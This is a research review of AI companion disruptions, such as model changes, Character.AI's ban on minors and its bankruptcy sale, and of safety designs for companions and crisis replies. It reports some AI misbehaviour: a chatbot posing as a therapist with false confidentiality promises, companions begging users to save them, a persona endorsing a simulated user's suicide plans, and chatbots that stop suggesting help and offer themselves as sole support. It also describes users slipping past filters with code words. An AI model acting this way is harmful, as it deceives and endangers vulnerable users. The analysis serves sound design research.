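GPT-5 may not be responsible for the whole decline in mood. OpenAI introduced rerouting to safety models that autumn, and an analysis with a single break in August cannot separate its effect from that of GPT-5. Threads about rerouting were the most negative of any topic (d = −1.12 compared with the rest), followed by threads about refusals (−0.91). Threads about how a new model had affected companions' replies were only mildly negative (−0.31). The sample may also have made the decline look steeper. It combined the forum's highest-scoring posts with its newest ones, so the later months probably contain more everyday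 complaints.

Some people preferred the new model. One was relieved that it was "not overblown". Another found their companion clearer, more emotionally intelligent and "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o too flattering, so the new model may have been both safer and more enjoyable for these users.

Others worked hard to restore their old companion. Most of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed used "anchor words", familiar phrases that they repeated until the model acted like the old companion again. One wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering a filter. Several moved their companion to another company's model or to one on their own computer. One person reported that their partner still said "all the same things" on Grok but was "maybe a little less poetic". These people did not plan to give up companionship, and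 the update had given some of them a reason to move to a service with fewer limits.

### Character.AI shuts out minors, then goes bankrupt

Character.AI restricted teenagers in stages, first giving them a version that limited romantic and other mature role-play. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by late November. Until then, they were limited to two hours of it a day. Teenagers therefore had about a month's warning and a gradual reduction, which was more than Replika's adult users had.

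Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban "much-needed" but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". They found little discussion of protections for minors on the forums they studied, so the reaction of most teenagers is unknown.

A year later, adults were at risk of losing their companions too. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and asked a Delaware court to let it sell nearly everything it owned, including users' chats. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

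Few Character.AI users can have expected their conversations to become an asset in the company's bankruptcy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the chats. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider appointing a privacy ombudsman but did not require one. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that a draft sale contract left out all nine conditions on user data set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. An early bid of $10 million depended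 on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

That bidder won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash came to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's technology, along with some of its legal claims, for $20 million. As of 5 December the court had approved neither deal. It was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete them around the end of the month.

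If the court agrees, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, which will move to the buyer. Minors' accounts and data will not be transferred, and the company does not say in its announcement what will happen to that data. The exclusion also depends on knowing who is a minor, and a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may well count as an adult. It also would not remove anything the company's models had already learned from minors' chats.

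The attorneys general worry about the transfer of chat histories to a buyer, but the transfer also allows the companions to continue. Users who want to continue a relationship need their history transferred, while those who regret what they told a chatbot need it deleted. Since no single default serves both groups, the court could require the buyer to ask each adult at their next login which they want, and to delete the chats of anyone who hasn't returned after, say, six months.

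### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues searched for events on 79 widely used apps and for services that had already closed. They included an event only if users had reacted badly to it or had lost access to a companion completely. They sorted the events into six types. The last column of the table shows the number of events that removed or substantially restricted something that supported the relationship, which the researchers call "relational discontinuity".

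| Type of disruption | Events | Example | High relational discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a service, model or character | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closes | 11 |
| Less time, fewer messages or a shorter history | 7 | Chai shows only the last 14 days of chat | 4 |
| Narrower limits on what users and companions may do | 5 | Character.AI restricts teenagers' romantic role-play | 5 |
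| New or altered model behind the same companion | 4 | Character.AI introduces its PipSqueak 2 model | 1 |
| Loss of one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat disappears from iPhones | 0 |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika ends erotic role-play | 1 |

They count the loss of GPT-4o as a withdrawal, because users could no longer reach that model.

To measure reactions to the 19 events with enough data, the researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to check every post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score the language of grief. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to help account for general changes in mood.

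After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, about 1.11% would afterwards. The 11.5% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 1% fall in the odds to a 25% rise.

The study tested four characteristics of each event rather than ranking the six types, which it could hardly have done with only one feature removal. Of the four, relational discontinuity had the most consistent link with a strong reaction. The immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger (95% interval 10% to 91%) for disruptions that scored high on it than for other disruptions, and the change for loneliness was 35% larger. Disruptions where the company offered no practical help with the transition had a 49% larger effect on loneliness. If these patterns hold,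 withdrawals, feature removals and limits on what companions may do are the most worrying types, because all 17 of those events scored high on relational discontinuity, while most changes of model did not.

The other two features mattered less than one might expect. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, although depression then grew faster by about 1.4% a day after poorly communicated events. The researchers also didn't detect a stronger reaction when an event affected children or another vulnerable group, but only nine of the 30 events did, and children are probably less likely to post on these forums.

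Many of the stronger reactions also faded faster. After disruptions with high relational discontinuity, the odds of anxiety fell by an extra 2.5% a day. The posts cover only two weeks, so they can't show whether a few people stayed in distress for months.

The software for detecting suicidal thoughts was trained on the forum r/SuicideWatch and works by recognising words and short phrases, so it may mistake grief for suicidal thinking. A user who writes that the company killed her companion, and that she can't go on without him, could be in danger or could be grieving. A shutdown may also prompt people who rarely post to do so. And since most events were included partly because users had complained, we can learn little from the averages about the many updates that nobody minded. The findings are a good reason to plan disruptions carefully, but they don't show how many people a disruption put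 at risk.

### Who took the companion away?

The same update can cause weeks of grief in one user and mild annoyance in another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues attribute the difference to how users interpret the update. Those who talked about their companion as a partner or friend tended to grieve, while those who called the companion "it" complained about poor service.

People who blamed the company often believed that the companion was intact but trapped, in one case "behind the Safety Layer", and tried to rescue it. Those who thought the companion itself had changed or had chosen to leave rarely tried to reverse the loss.

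One person kept trying to rescue a companion by loading archives of conversations and letters into new chats, knowing that it would sooner or later break down again. They felt addicted to what they called a "cyclical sequence of pain" and unable to stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that users who think a loss is reversible can get stuck, and that companies should make endings unambiguous. That seems right when the loss is permanent, but users in the two best-known cases had reason to hope, since both Replika and OpenAI gave in at least in part.

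People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One, who had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, left to live that life offline. Another made strict rules, including no "one last message". Leaving could still hurt, and a married man felt "empty" after deleting an app in which he played a prince with a loyal knight. People who choose to leave may also be readier to do so than people whose companion disappears, so their experience doesn't show that letting everyone else decide when to leave would spare them the pain.

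### A companion that is meant to end

The researchers then drew screens for a companion designed to end. It appears as a cloud because everyone knows clouds disperse. When a socially anxious user has managed to contact a friend, the app suggests ending the connection. The cloud explains that their connection has a beginning, a middle and an end, and that the user will keep what they have practised. A shared ritual then marks the companion as something that mattered but was not a person, and the app lists what the user has done, such as keeping up friendships. Other screens keep role-play in a labelled mode with a visible exit, or help the user write to somebody they haven't spoken to for a while.

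Nobody has yet tested these designs on users. They suit someone who wants to practise relating to people and has people to practise for, but Ines less well. A housebound user who values a companion because it won't leave may not like them at all. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accept that some users have no better source of support to move on to, and that some may prefer an AI.

If people accept losing a companion more readily when they think it chose to leave, a company that wanted a quiet shutdown could have every companion say it felt ready to go. That might spare some users from trying to rescue their companions, but it would exploit their belief that the companion has a will of its own. The companion could just as gently tell them the truth, that the company is closing the service on a certain date.

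### Notice, farewells, records and support

Advance notice has the best experimental support of these measures. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. But losing a character met in an experiment is a much smaller loss than losing a partner of two years. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice, which Do and colleagues counted as adequate. Most of the 58 users in an earlier study still found the closure emotionally difficult, and many described it as a death. Notice may also move some of the distress to the day of the announcement, which Do and colleagues could not measure because they used one date per event.

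A farewell period lets people say what they want to and save what they want to keep. When a company changes the model, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as OpenAI in effect did for subscribers after August 2025. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also suggest a "sunset mode", in which the companion can talk about the coming change. The company would have to test that mode carefully, because a companion that begs its user to save it, as some have done, would make the farewell feel like an emergency.

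Exporting their conversations gives people a record to keep and makes them less dependent on the company. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, let users do this when it shifted its focus to business customers. A readable file is enough for someone who wants to remember the companion, but rebuilding it elsewhere also requires its instructions and memory notes. The company behind Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, went further when its funding collapsed, releasing OpenMoxie, software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions after the company's servers closed.

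We know least about which kind of support helps. Do and colleagues gave a company credit for any practical measure, so a refund counted as much as an export tool or a referral to mental health services. Companies offered such measures in only eight of the 30 events, and those that did may have handled other things well too. The result suggests that some practical support is better than none, but it doesn't show which measure a company should offer first. For a child who is losing a companion, it seems sensible to start by telling the parents and suggesting a person the child could talk to.

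### Would a gentler ending prolong a harmful attachment?

If a companion was harming someone, making its loss easier could be a mistake. A farewell period gives a dependent user more weeks with the companion, and an archive gives them material to rebuild it. The person in the "cyclical sequence of pain" had many archives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues themselves warn that theories of grief that encourage people to keep a bond with the dead could reinforce dependence on a companion. Giving in to protests may also teach people that enough distress will bring a companion back.

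The objection is strong against endings that stay open, but weaker against a short farewell with a fixed date, after which the companion is permanently gone. An abrupt cut-off doesn't end the attachment either, and it may send a dependent user to a competitor that has weaker safeguards. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed praised Grok for its relative lack of guardrails.

The right length for a farewell also depends on what the companion is doing. If it encourages self-harm or sexualises a child, the company should stop it at once and put its effort into human support, because a two-week farewell would prolong the harm. If it takes up too many of an adult's evenings, a month's notice is unlikely to do much damage.

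No one has shown whether gentler endings lead to less dependence or more. A company that is already closing could test this without taking a companion from anyone who would otherwise have kept it. It could give all users the same notice and a readable copy of their chat history, then offer a guided farewell to a randomly chosen half. Three months later, researchers could ask both groups how they were sleeping, how often they saw other people, and whether they had rebuilt the companion elsewhere.

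## Which safety designs keep the conversation fluid and the user in control?

Few companion services shut down in any given month, so users' safety depends mostly on how their companion behaves day to day. Researchers have proposed many designs that protect people without changing how the companion talks or locking anyone out. They have tested few of these designs on people who already have a companion, and much of the evidence comes from interviews or from other kinds of chatbot.

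### Limits set in advance

Users can limit which topics a companion raises, how intimate it becomes, how often it takes the initiative and what it remembers. Some people already do this informally. Lee and colleagues describe users who set firmer boundaries after their companion behaved hurtfully, although one user said the companion had suggested many of them.

Because a model may break a limit in its instructions, Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "companion harness", software around the model that controls what text it receives, what it may do and which replies reach the user. To enforce a ban on questions about Ines's sister after ten at night, the harness would leave notes about the quarrel out of that text, since the model is likely to return to the subject if they are included. It would also check each draft reply, and would have to recognise "How are things at home?" as a question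 about the sister.

Ines might want Theo to forget the quarrel, or to remember it but not bring it up, so she needs a separate setting for each. Software could learn some of this from how she talks. The interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) suggest that when users close a subject, redirect the conversation or start afresh, they also show what the companion should not bring up later. Memory can still keep a character recognisable without reopening an old subject. One participant described a role-play character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a familiar gesture without mentioning the earlier occasion.

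Limits on intimacy need to be just as easy to change. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the social platform Soul, found that he became intimate so fast that users felt less safe. The paper recommends letting users choose the starting level of intimacy, negotiate changes and withdraw permission at any time. Users should also be able to decide which topics the companion may remember, and whether it remembers them after the session ends.

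Companies may be able to offer some of these controls without making their chatbots much less appealing. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot, and someone who has talked to the same companion for two years would probably miss its memory more.

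The main weakness of advance limits is that people can't foresee every conversation. If Ines bans her sister as a topic and then writes something despairing about her, a strict filter could make Theo change the subject when he should stay with it. A topic limit should therefore stop the companion from raising a subject but not from answering when the user raises it. Few people will work through a long page of settings, so Yun and colleagues suggest asking early about a few preferences, such as pace and depth, and offering a choice between a "listening mode" that follows the user and a "coaching mode" that leads. Namvarpour and colleagues also warn that people who own and shape more of the relationship may become more attached to it and feel its loss more personally.

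### Explanations on request

When Theo brings up the quarrel again, Ines might want to know why. Yun and colleagues' "translucent design" would let her ask and get a partial answer, limited to what affects the next step, such as the companion's current aim or the memory it is using. She could then change it immediately. For example, the app might show that a saved note marks the quarrel as unfinished and that Theo has an instruction to follow up on such notes, with a button to turn the instruction off. Users who don't want to see this information wouldn't have to.

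Nobody has tested this as a working feature. The best related evidence concerns politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Participants saw no label, a label saying the content was AI-generated, or that label plus the chatbot's instructions. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 6.3 points among those who had read the instructions.

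Knowing a chatbot's aim therefore seems to help protect people from it. However, people who had read the instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen nothing. Someone who has considered a companion a friend for two years might react more strongly to learning that it has instructions.

But those participants saw the instructions whether or not they wanted to, while translucent design informs only people who ask. Someone who doesn't suspect a hidden aim has no reason to ask about it. Companies could leave harmless aims, such as varying the topics, for curious users to look up. They should tell every user about any aim that serves the company against the user's interests, such as prolonging a session or selling a subscription.

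An explanation of a reply also has to be true. If the model writes the explanation, it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the reply, so the app should take the explanation from its own records of instructions and retrieved notes. Users still depend on the company to report its aims honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### No claims to be human, hurt or abandoned

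A companion can have a strong character without claiming to be human or to suffer when the user leaves. Namvarpour and colleagues would let it have stable preferences, a sense of humour and an emotional style, but not jealousy, neediness or distress at a goodbye. Theo could still tell Ines that her favourite film is dreadful, but not that he had waited up for her. Before the user sees a farewell, the harness could check it and replace it if it tries to make her feel guilty or claims that the companion will suffer.

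No experiment has removed only a companion's claims to have life experiences and then followed its users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale than the colder versions did when the conversations ended. Such claims may account for only part of that difference.

Some users would miss the claims. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed suggested that a companion who had become genuinely invested might well fear being ignored. To someone who thinks this way, a cheerful goodbye could seem indifferent. But people may want something different from a chatbot during a bad period. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of seven qualities in a reply, respondents rated honesty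 about uncertainty and limitations the most important and emotional warmth the least, though they rated both highly.

Rules against companions expressing jealousy or heartbreak need an exception for fiction, because a mafia romance would be worse if no character could be jealous. A character can be heartbroken within the story as long as the software stops expressing heartbreak when the user closes the app. The software will sometimes incorrectly identify where the story ends, particularly with users who never fully step out of it.

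The same rule should cover promises the company can't keep. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) recommends limiting repeated assurances of privacy or exclusivity, which make users feel they share control of a secret that the company holds. Banning pleas and false promises would still allow the "one more thing" tease, which kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments, because a companion can tease without claiming to have feelings.

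### Reminders that the companion is an AI

New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The reminders are meant to make users less attached to the chatbot.

The British experiment gives a reason to doubt that reminders do much. The AI label stayed on screen throughout the chat, and 97.8% of the people who had it remembered it afterwards. Their support for the policy still rose by 13.1 points, about as much as with no label, and they felt just as warmly towards the chatbot. They had learned nothing new, because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI. (Nearly a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.)

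Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo go further and argue that reminders can do harm (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They point out that many people confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. It could also hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is their only support, by telling them that it isn't a person. They fear that in the worst case, someone may want to leave this reality to join the companion, a wish that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide.

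Their article is an opinion piece, and the evidence for distress is mostly testimony. One Character.AI user surveyed by Zhang and colleagues wrote that remembering the bot was fictitious while in a low mood meant "doubling down on loneliness". This user had remembered without being prompted, so the comment shows that the thought can hurt, but not that reminders would make it more frequent. The British experiment found no harm from the label, but its participants had only a short political chat with an unfamiliar chatbot. Researchers have not yet compared isolated companion users who get reminders with those who don't.

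Until they do, it makes more sense to remind users when they seem confused than at fixed intervals. A companion should answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human, and should correct a user who seems to believe it can meet them in person. A notice every three hours would reach that user late and interrupt thousands of others who were never confused. Children may need more frequent reminders, but the British study included only adults.

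### Breaks, and prompts towards other people

Designers of other apps have tried many ways to interrupt long use. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a dialog box after 20 minutes with the choice to exit or continue, and a screen that gradually darkens so that people have time to finish. The darkening screen seems better suited to a companion, because a conversation needs an ending. Theo could do the same by bringing a story to a resting point.

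Long sessions may be the wrong trigger, however. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to chatbots and how their use changes over time indicate dependence better than session length does. A 20-minute limit would interrupt someone enjoying an occasional long story but miss someone who opens the app for two minutes whenever a friend is slow to reply. A weekly summary comparing this month's use with last month's would fit these findings better.

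A break suggestion also works only if the user takes it. Eom and colleagues object that usage warnings assume people will stop once informed, although the product may encourage them to continue. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) recommends easy exits and supportive cues within the conversation over rigid time limits, partly because many of the teenagers it describes already wanted to cut down. Such cues could help people who want to use a companion less, but there is little reason to expect them to work on others.

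Somewhat better evidence supports encouraging users to contact other people. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot had more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggesting professional or crisis support showed no such link, although people overwhelmingly approved of it. Respondents answered from memory, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned one, so the suggestion may not have caused the contact.

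The survey also helps explain why "You should talk to someone" often fails. The most common reason for turning to AI, selected by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone but didn't want to burden them. A more useful prompt would make the request smaller, for example by helping the user choose someone safe and write a two-line message asking whether they are free on Thursday. The companion shouldn't promise that the friend will respond kindly, or assume that a relative is safe because the user mentions her often.

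### Help in the companion's own voice

Ni and Yang propose the Compassionate Completion Standard to replace abrupt refusals. They borrow from counselling, where a therapist who has upset a client is expected to acknowledge it and repair the relationship.

Before any crisis, the companion explains that it is an AI with safety rules and that it will tell the user if a conversation reaches them. If the software later detects a risk, the companion keeps talking but slows down. It acknowledges the person's feelings, then says plainly that a rule may limit the topic. Next it offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to someone the person trusts or a plan for calling a helpline. It also takes responsibility for the interruption, saying, for example, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." Finally, it helps the person prepare what to say to whoever they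 contact, checks that the plan suits them and lets them resume the conversation.

Nobody has tested the standard on users, and Ni and Yang call it a design hypothesis. They want randomised trials to check whether the gentle steps prolong dangerous conversations. The order of the steps is also a problem, because someone in immediate danger shouldn't have to go through several rounds of validation before seeing a number to call. None of the sample lines asks whether the person is thinking about suicide. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) instead models the chatbot on teachers, religious leaders and others who train to recognise a crisis and connect people to help. The chatbot would ask directly about suicide once it detects warning signs, and could then help write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line.

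A familiar voice probably makes such help easier to accept, though the evidence is indirect. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank six replies to someone who discloses thoughts of suicide. A reply that acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources ranked first, ahead of one that showed the resources immediately. A standard notice in an unfamiliar tone is also very generic, and people who had received more generic or repetitive replies reported worse outcomes (r = .37), even after the researchers adjusted for distress and frequency of use.

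The familiar voice can also become a substitute for help. In the same survey, people tended to rely more on AI when their chatbot acted like a therapist (r = .33), promised confidentiality (r = .28) or encouraged them to keep talking to it (r = .24). These are correlations, and people who already relied on a chatbot may have led it to behave this way.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) show how the substitution can happen within two messages. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, nearly always in its first reply. After that, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost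 always stopped at the first refusal (an average of 0.01). The chatbots that gave up sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support (ρ = −0.80). When the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about the user's safety, as the Claude models nearly always did, but it no longer mentioned anyone else.

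A warm persona can fail much worse than this. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test in which a "Friend" character talked with a simulated elderly widow who was planning suicide. The character called her preparations "loving" and "practical", and gave no crisis resource in 20 turns. Keeping a persona's voice is therefore safe only if something other than the persona determines what the chatbot may endorse.

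What a familiar voice offers probably deepens reliance more than the voice itself. If Theo says only "I'm here", he offers Ines no help but himself. He could be just as warm and still direct her to someone else by also asking which friend she could ring.

### One message at one in the morning

In another invented example, Ines has been telling Theo about work. At one in the morning she writes, "Everyone would sleep better if I wasn't around." She may be feeling sorry for herself after a bad day, or she may be thinking about killing herself. If the software notices the remark, here are four ways it could respond.

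In an abrupt refusal, Ines sees a message saying that the conversation can't continue, along with a helpline number. This may be enough if she is in danger and calls. If she doesn't call, nobody learns anything more about how she is, and the refusal has confirmed her suspicion that she is too much for people.

*Rerouting* hands the conversation to a different model, which may be better than Theo's at judging risk. The new model asks careful questions in an unfamiliar tone. Ines might answer them, or she might write "never mind, I'm fine" to get Theo back. The company could reduce the shock by giving the new model Theo's manner and telling Ines about the change.

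*The same voice, with a route to human help.* Theo asks whether she means she is thinking about killing herself, and a helpline button appears beside the chat. She says she sometimes thinks about it but won't do anything tonight. He says he is glad she told him, but as an AI he can't come round or check on her, so he would like someone else to know. She says she doesn't want to bother anyone. He asks who would mind least, and together they write to her friend Maya: "Rough night. Could you ring me tomorrow?"

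*Users can agree on a crisis plan in advance.* In spring, when she was calm, Ines told the app what she tends to say when things get bad, including "better off without me." She asked Theo to be blunt, to suggest contacting Maya rather than her sister, and to offer a text line because she hates phone calls. Now he reminds her of the plan and starts from it. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) recommends plans of this kind, modelled on the "advance directives" in which people with recurring mental health crises record how they want others to treat them.

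| Response | Danger caught | Flow kept | Control left to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt refusal | Hint noticed, but no follow-up | None | Only whether to call |
| Rerouting | Possibly the most, if the new model judges risk better | Little, unless it keeps Theo's manner | Little, unless she can see what changed |
| Same voice and a human route | Much, if Theo asks directly; little, if he just agrees with her | Most | She chooses whom to contact |
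| Earlier plan | Includes her own warning signs, but may be out of date | Most, since she expects the question | Most, as long as she can revise it |

These ratings are judgements, since no study has compared the four. The plan looks best for users who have one, and Theo's voice is the natural way to deliver it. A separate check should still monitor the conversation, because Theo's model might fail to detect the hint or might go along with it. Most people will have no plan, so the default should be a direct question with a way to reach a person.

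Varadarajan and colleagues' survey gives another reason to ask people in advance. An immediate connection to a human was the first choice of 21.8% of respondents and the last choice of 24.8%, so no single default can suit everyone. The average preference for resources or a handover over continued conversation was 1.30 ranks among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk, so it was weakest among the people most likely to need a handover. Some had practical reasons. One person's husband has Alzheimer's disease and would have nobody to look after him if that person went into hospital. Unlike a helpline banner, a plan made in advance could name a neighbour to look after him.

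Plans can fail as well. Maya may have moved abroad, or Ines may be ashamed of needing the plan and reject all of it. What Theo does after a "no" then matters more than how he began. Of 8,818 replies in Nepal and colleagues' tests that urged a user to get help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. Theo could ask that, offer something smaller and come back to it later in the conversation, instead of repeating the number ten times or dropping the matter. (Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that apps may add, and their user refused in the same words whatever the chatbot said. Real people may be easier to persuade, or harder.)

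### Where the conversation should be less smooth

Theo deliberately responded to Ines's remark with an awkward, direct question. A joke and another question about work would have been smoother and might have made her feel better for a minute, but nobody would have found out what she meant. Designers call such obstacles friction, and a companion needs some wherever an easy next step could commit the user to something she hasn't thought about.

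Sexual or romantic escalation is one such step, because a character who moves fluently from flirting to sex can carry someone past the point where they would have said no. Disclosure is another, and *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* recommends warnings at moments of high disclosure, worded to suit the relationship. Before Ines names a colleague who has committed a crime, Theo could mention that the company stores what she writes. A third is a serious decision, such as stopping medication, where a pause is better than instant agreement. One system listed in the study of chatbot frictions withholds an AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so that people can form their own view. A companion could do this more naturally by asking Ines what she thinks before giving its own view.

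*Drag or Traction* (2026) tested friction on designers using AI to generate ideas and found that the same obstacle helped some participants and put off others. Without friction, one designer copied the AI's output word for word, which is the habit friction is meant to break, yet the same designer rejected friction outright. The study concludes that friction should be "a nudge, not a trap", but acknowledges that an obstacle people can easily skip may achieve nothing. Repeated warnings also tire people, so a company should save them for a few important moments.

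Friction in the wrong place can harm users. *The Agony of Opacity* warns that added steps could discourage distressed people from seeking support, since ease is a large part of why they came to a chatbot. A sensible design would slow down steps that deepen a user's commitment and make it effortless to leave or to reach a person. Many products instead let users buy a subscription with one tap and have the character plead with them when they try to leave.

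### Testing a design over many sessions

A design that people like at first may be bad for them within a month. Kirk and colleagues found that people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew by about two points a week, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. This happened even as their sense that it understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. A test that stopped after one session would have recorded only the early appeal, and one that stopped before the last week would have missed most of the increase in sadness.

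A trial probably needs to last at least three weeks, because companion users in the study by Hwang and colleagues took that long to start seeing an unfamiliar chatbot much as they saw their own companion. Earlier results may mostly reflect novelty. To measure dependence, a trial of several months would be better, with another survey after it ends.

A trial's comparison group matters as much as its length. Without the word-game group in the 21-day trial, researchers might have blamed the companion for an ordinary daily habit. For testing a safety design, the best comparison is the same companion without that design. Namvarpour and colleagues propose comparing companions with and without the harness, memory that the user controls with memory that the platform controls, and pressuring farewells with plain ones. Researchers could test two designs at once by randomly giving each person user-set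 limits or none and, separately, explanations on request or none, so that everyone counts towards both comparisons.

Such trials need to be large because the effects of any one feature are likely to be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each. That is about 390 people per group for *d* = 0.2 and about 1,570 for *d* = 0.1. If 11% drop out, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial, detecting the smaller effect would require about 1,760 recruits per group. A company with millions of users could recruit that many people far more easily than a university could.

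Researchers should treat satisfaction as a secondary outcome and record whether users could stop when they meant to, how often the companion broke a limit they had set, and whether they spent less time with others in person, which Zhang and colleagues linked to lower well-being. *The Agony of Opacity* suggests pairing a scale for users' sense of agency with one for whether they still find the support acceptable, since a design could easily improve one and worsen the other. The analysis also has to include everyone who quit. If the people most annoyed by a break reminder switch to a companion without one, the remaining users will look healthier and the reminder will seem to have worked.

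Developers can first test crisis designs on simulated users who refuse help, change the subject and return to the crisis days later. They can then compare, with real users, two responses that clinicians already consider safe, such as a standard referral in the companion's voice and the same referral followed by a question about what makes it hard to call. The better response is the one that leads more people to reach someone, which the company can learn only by asking them afterwards.

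## When may protection override the user's choice?

A trial might show that break reminders help users of AI companions sleep better and see more of their friends. That wouldn't settle whether a company may impose the reminders on an adult who has tried them and wants to turn them off.

Paternalism means limiting people's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill, its best-known critic, imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought others could pull him back if he didn't know about the danger, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he might get across safely, they should only warn him. Mill made exceptions for children and for people too agitated or absorbed to think clearly, and much of the argument about AI companions is over how widely those exceptions should apply.

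### Freedom and protection for adults

Adults are free to make choices others disapprove of, such as reading mafia romances, staying up until three or marrying someone their friends dislike. They usually know better than a company what a companion gives them and what they would have without it. A rule also restricts every user, even though the worst harms fall on a few, and most studies can't show whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappiness led to heavy use. If a housebound user has nobody to call, a restriction meant to send her back to human company may leave her with no company at all.

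The company behind an AI companion has already decided what it remembers, when it sends messages and how it responds to a goodbye. If a regulator forbids guilt-inducing farewells, it overrides the company's choice, and the user loses nothing they asked for. Protection may also be justified when a harm is irreversible or affects other people. Knox and colleagues consider harms to users' other relationships and to society, though a hobby such as golf can also take people away from their families.

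Adults might want protections that companies reserve for children. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that ChatGPT's teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. He considers the teen version an admission that OpenAI could switch off harmful features for adults but chooses not to. However, treating adults and children differently is normal, and plenty of adults like the features he objects to. OpenAI could address most of his complaint by letting any adult turn on the teen settings.

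### Where the Stanford workshop split

According to Linthicum and colleagues, participants at the November 2025 Stanford workshop disagreed about where protection becomes paternalism, how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, and how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster. The participants included staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI, as well as researchers and campaigners.

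Erotic role-play is probably the easier of the first two. An adult who asks for an erotic scene knows what she is asking for and can buy similar material in a bookshop. A company still has good reason to stop a character from pushing sex on a user who has declined it, but doing so protects the user's choice rather than overriding it.

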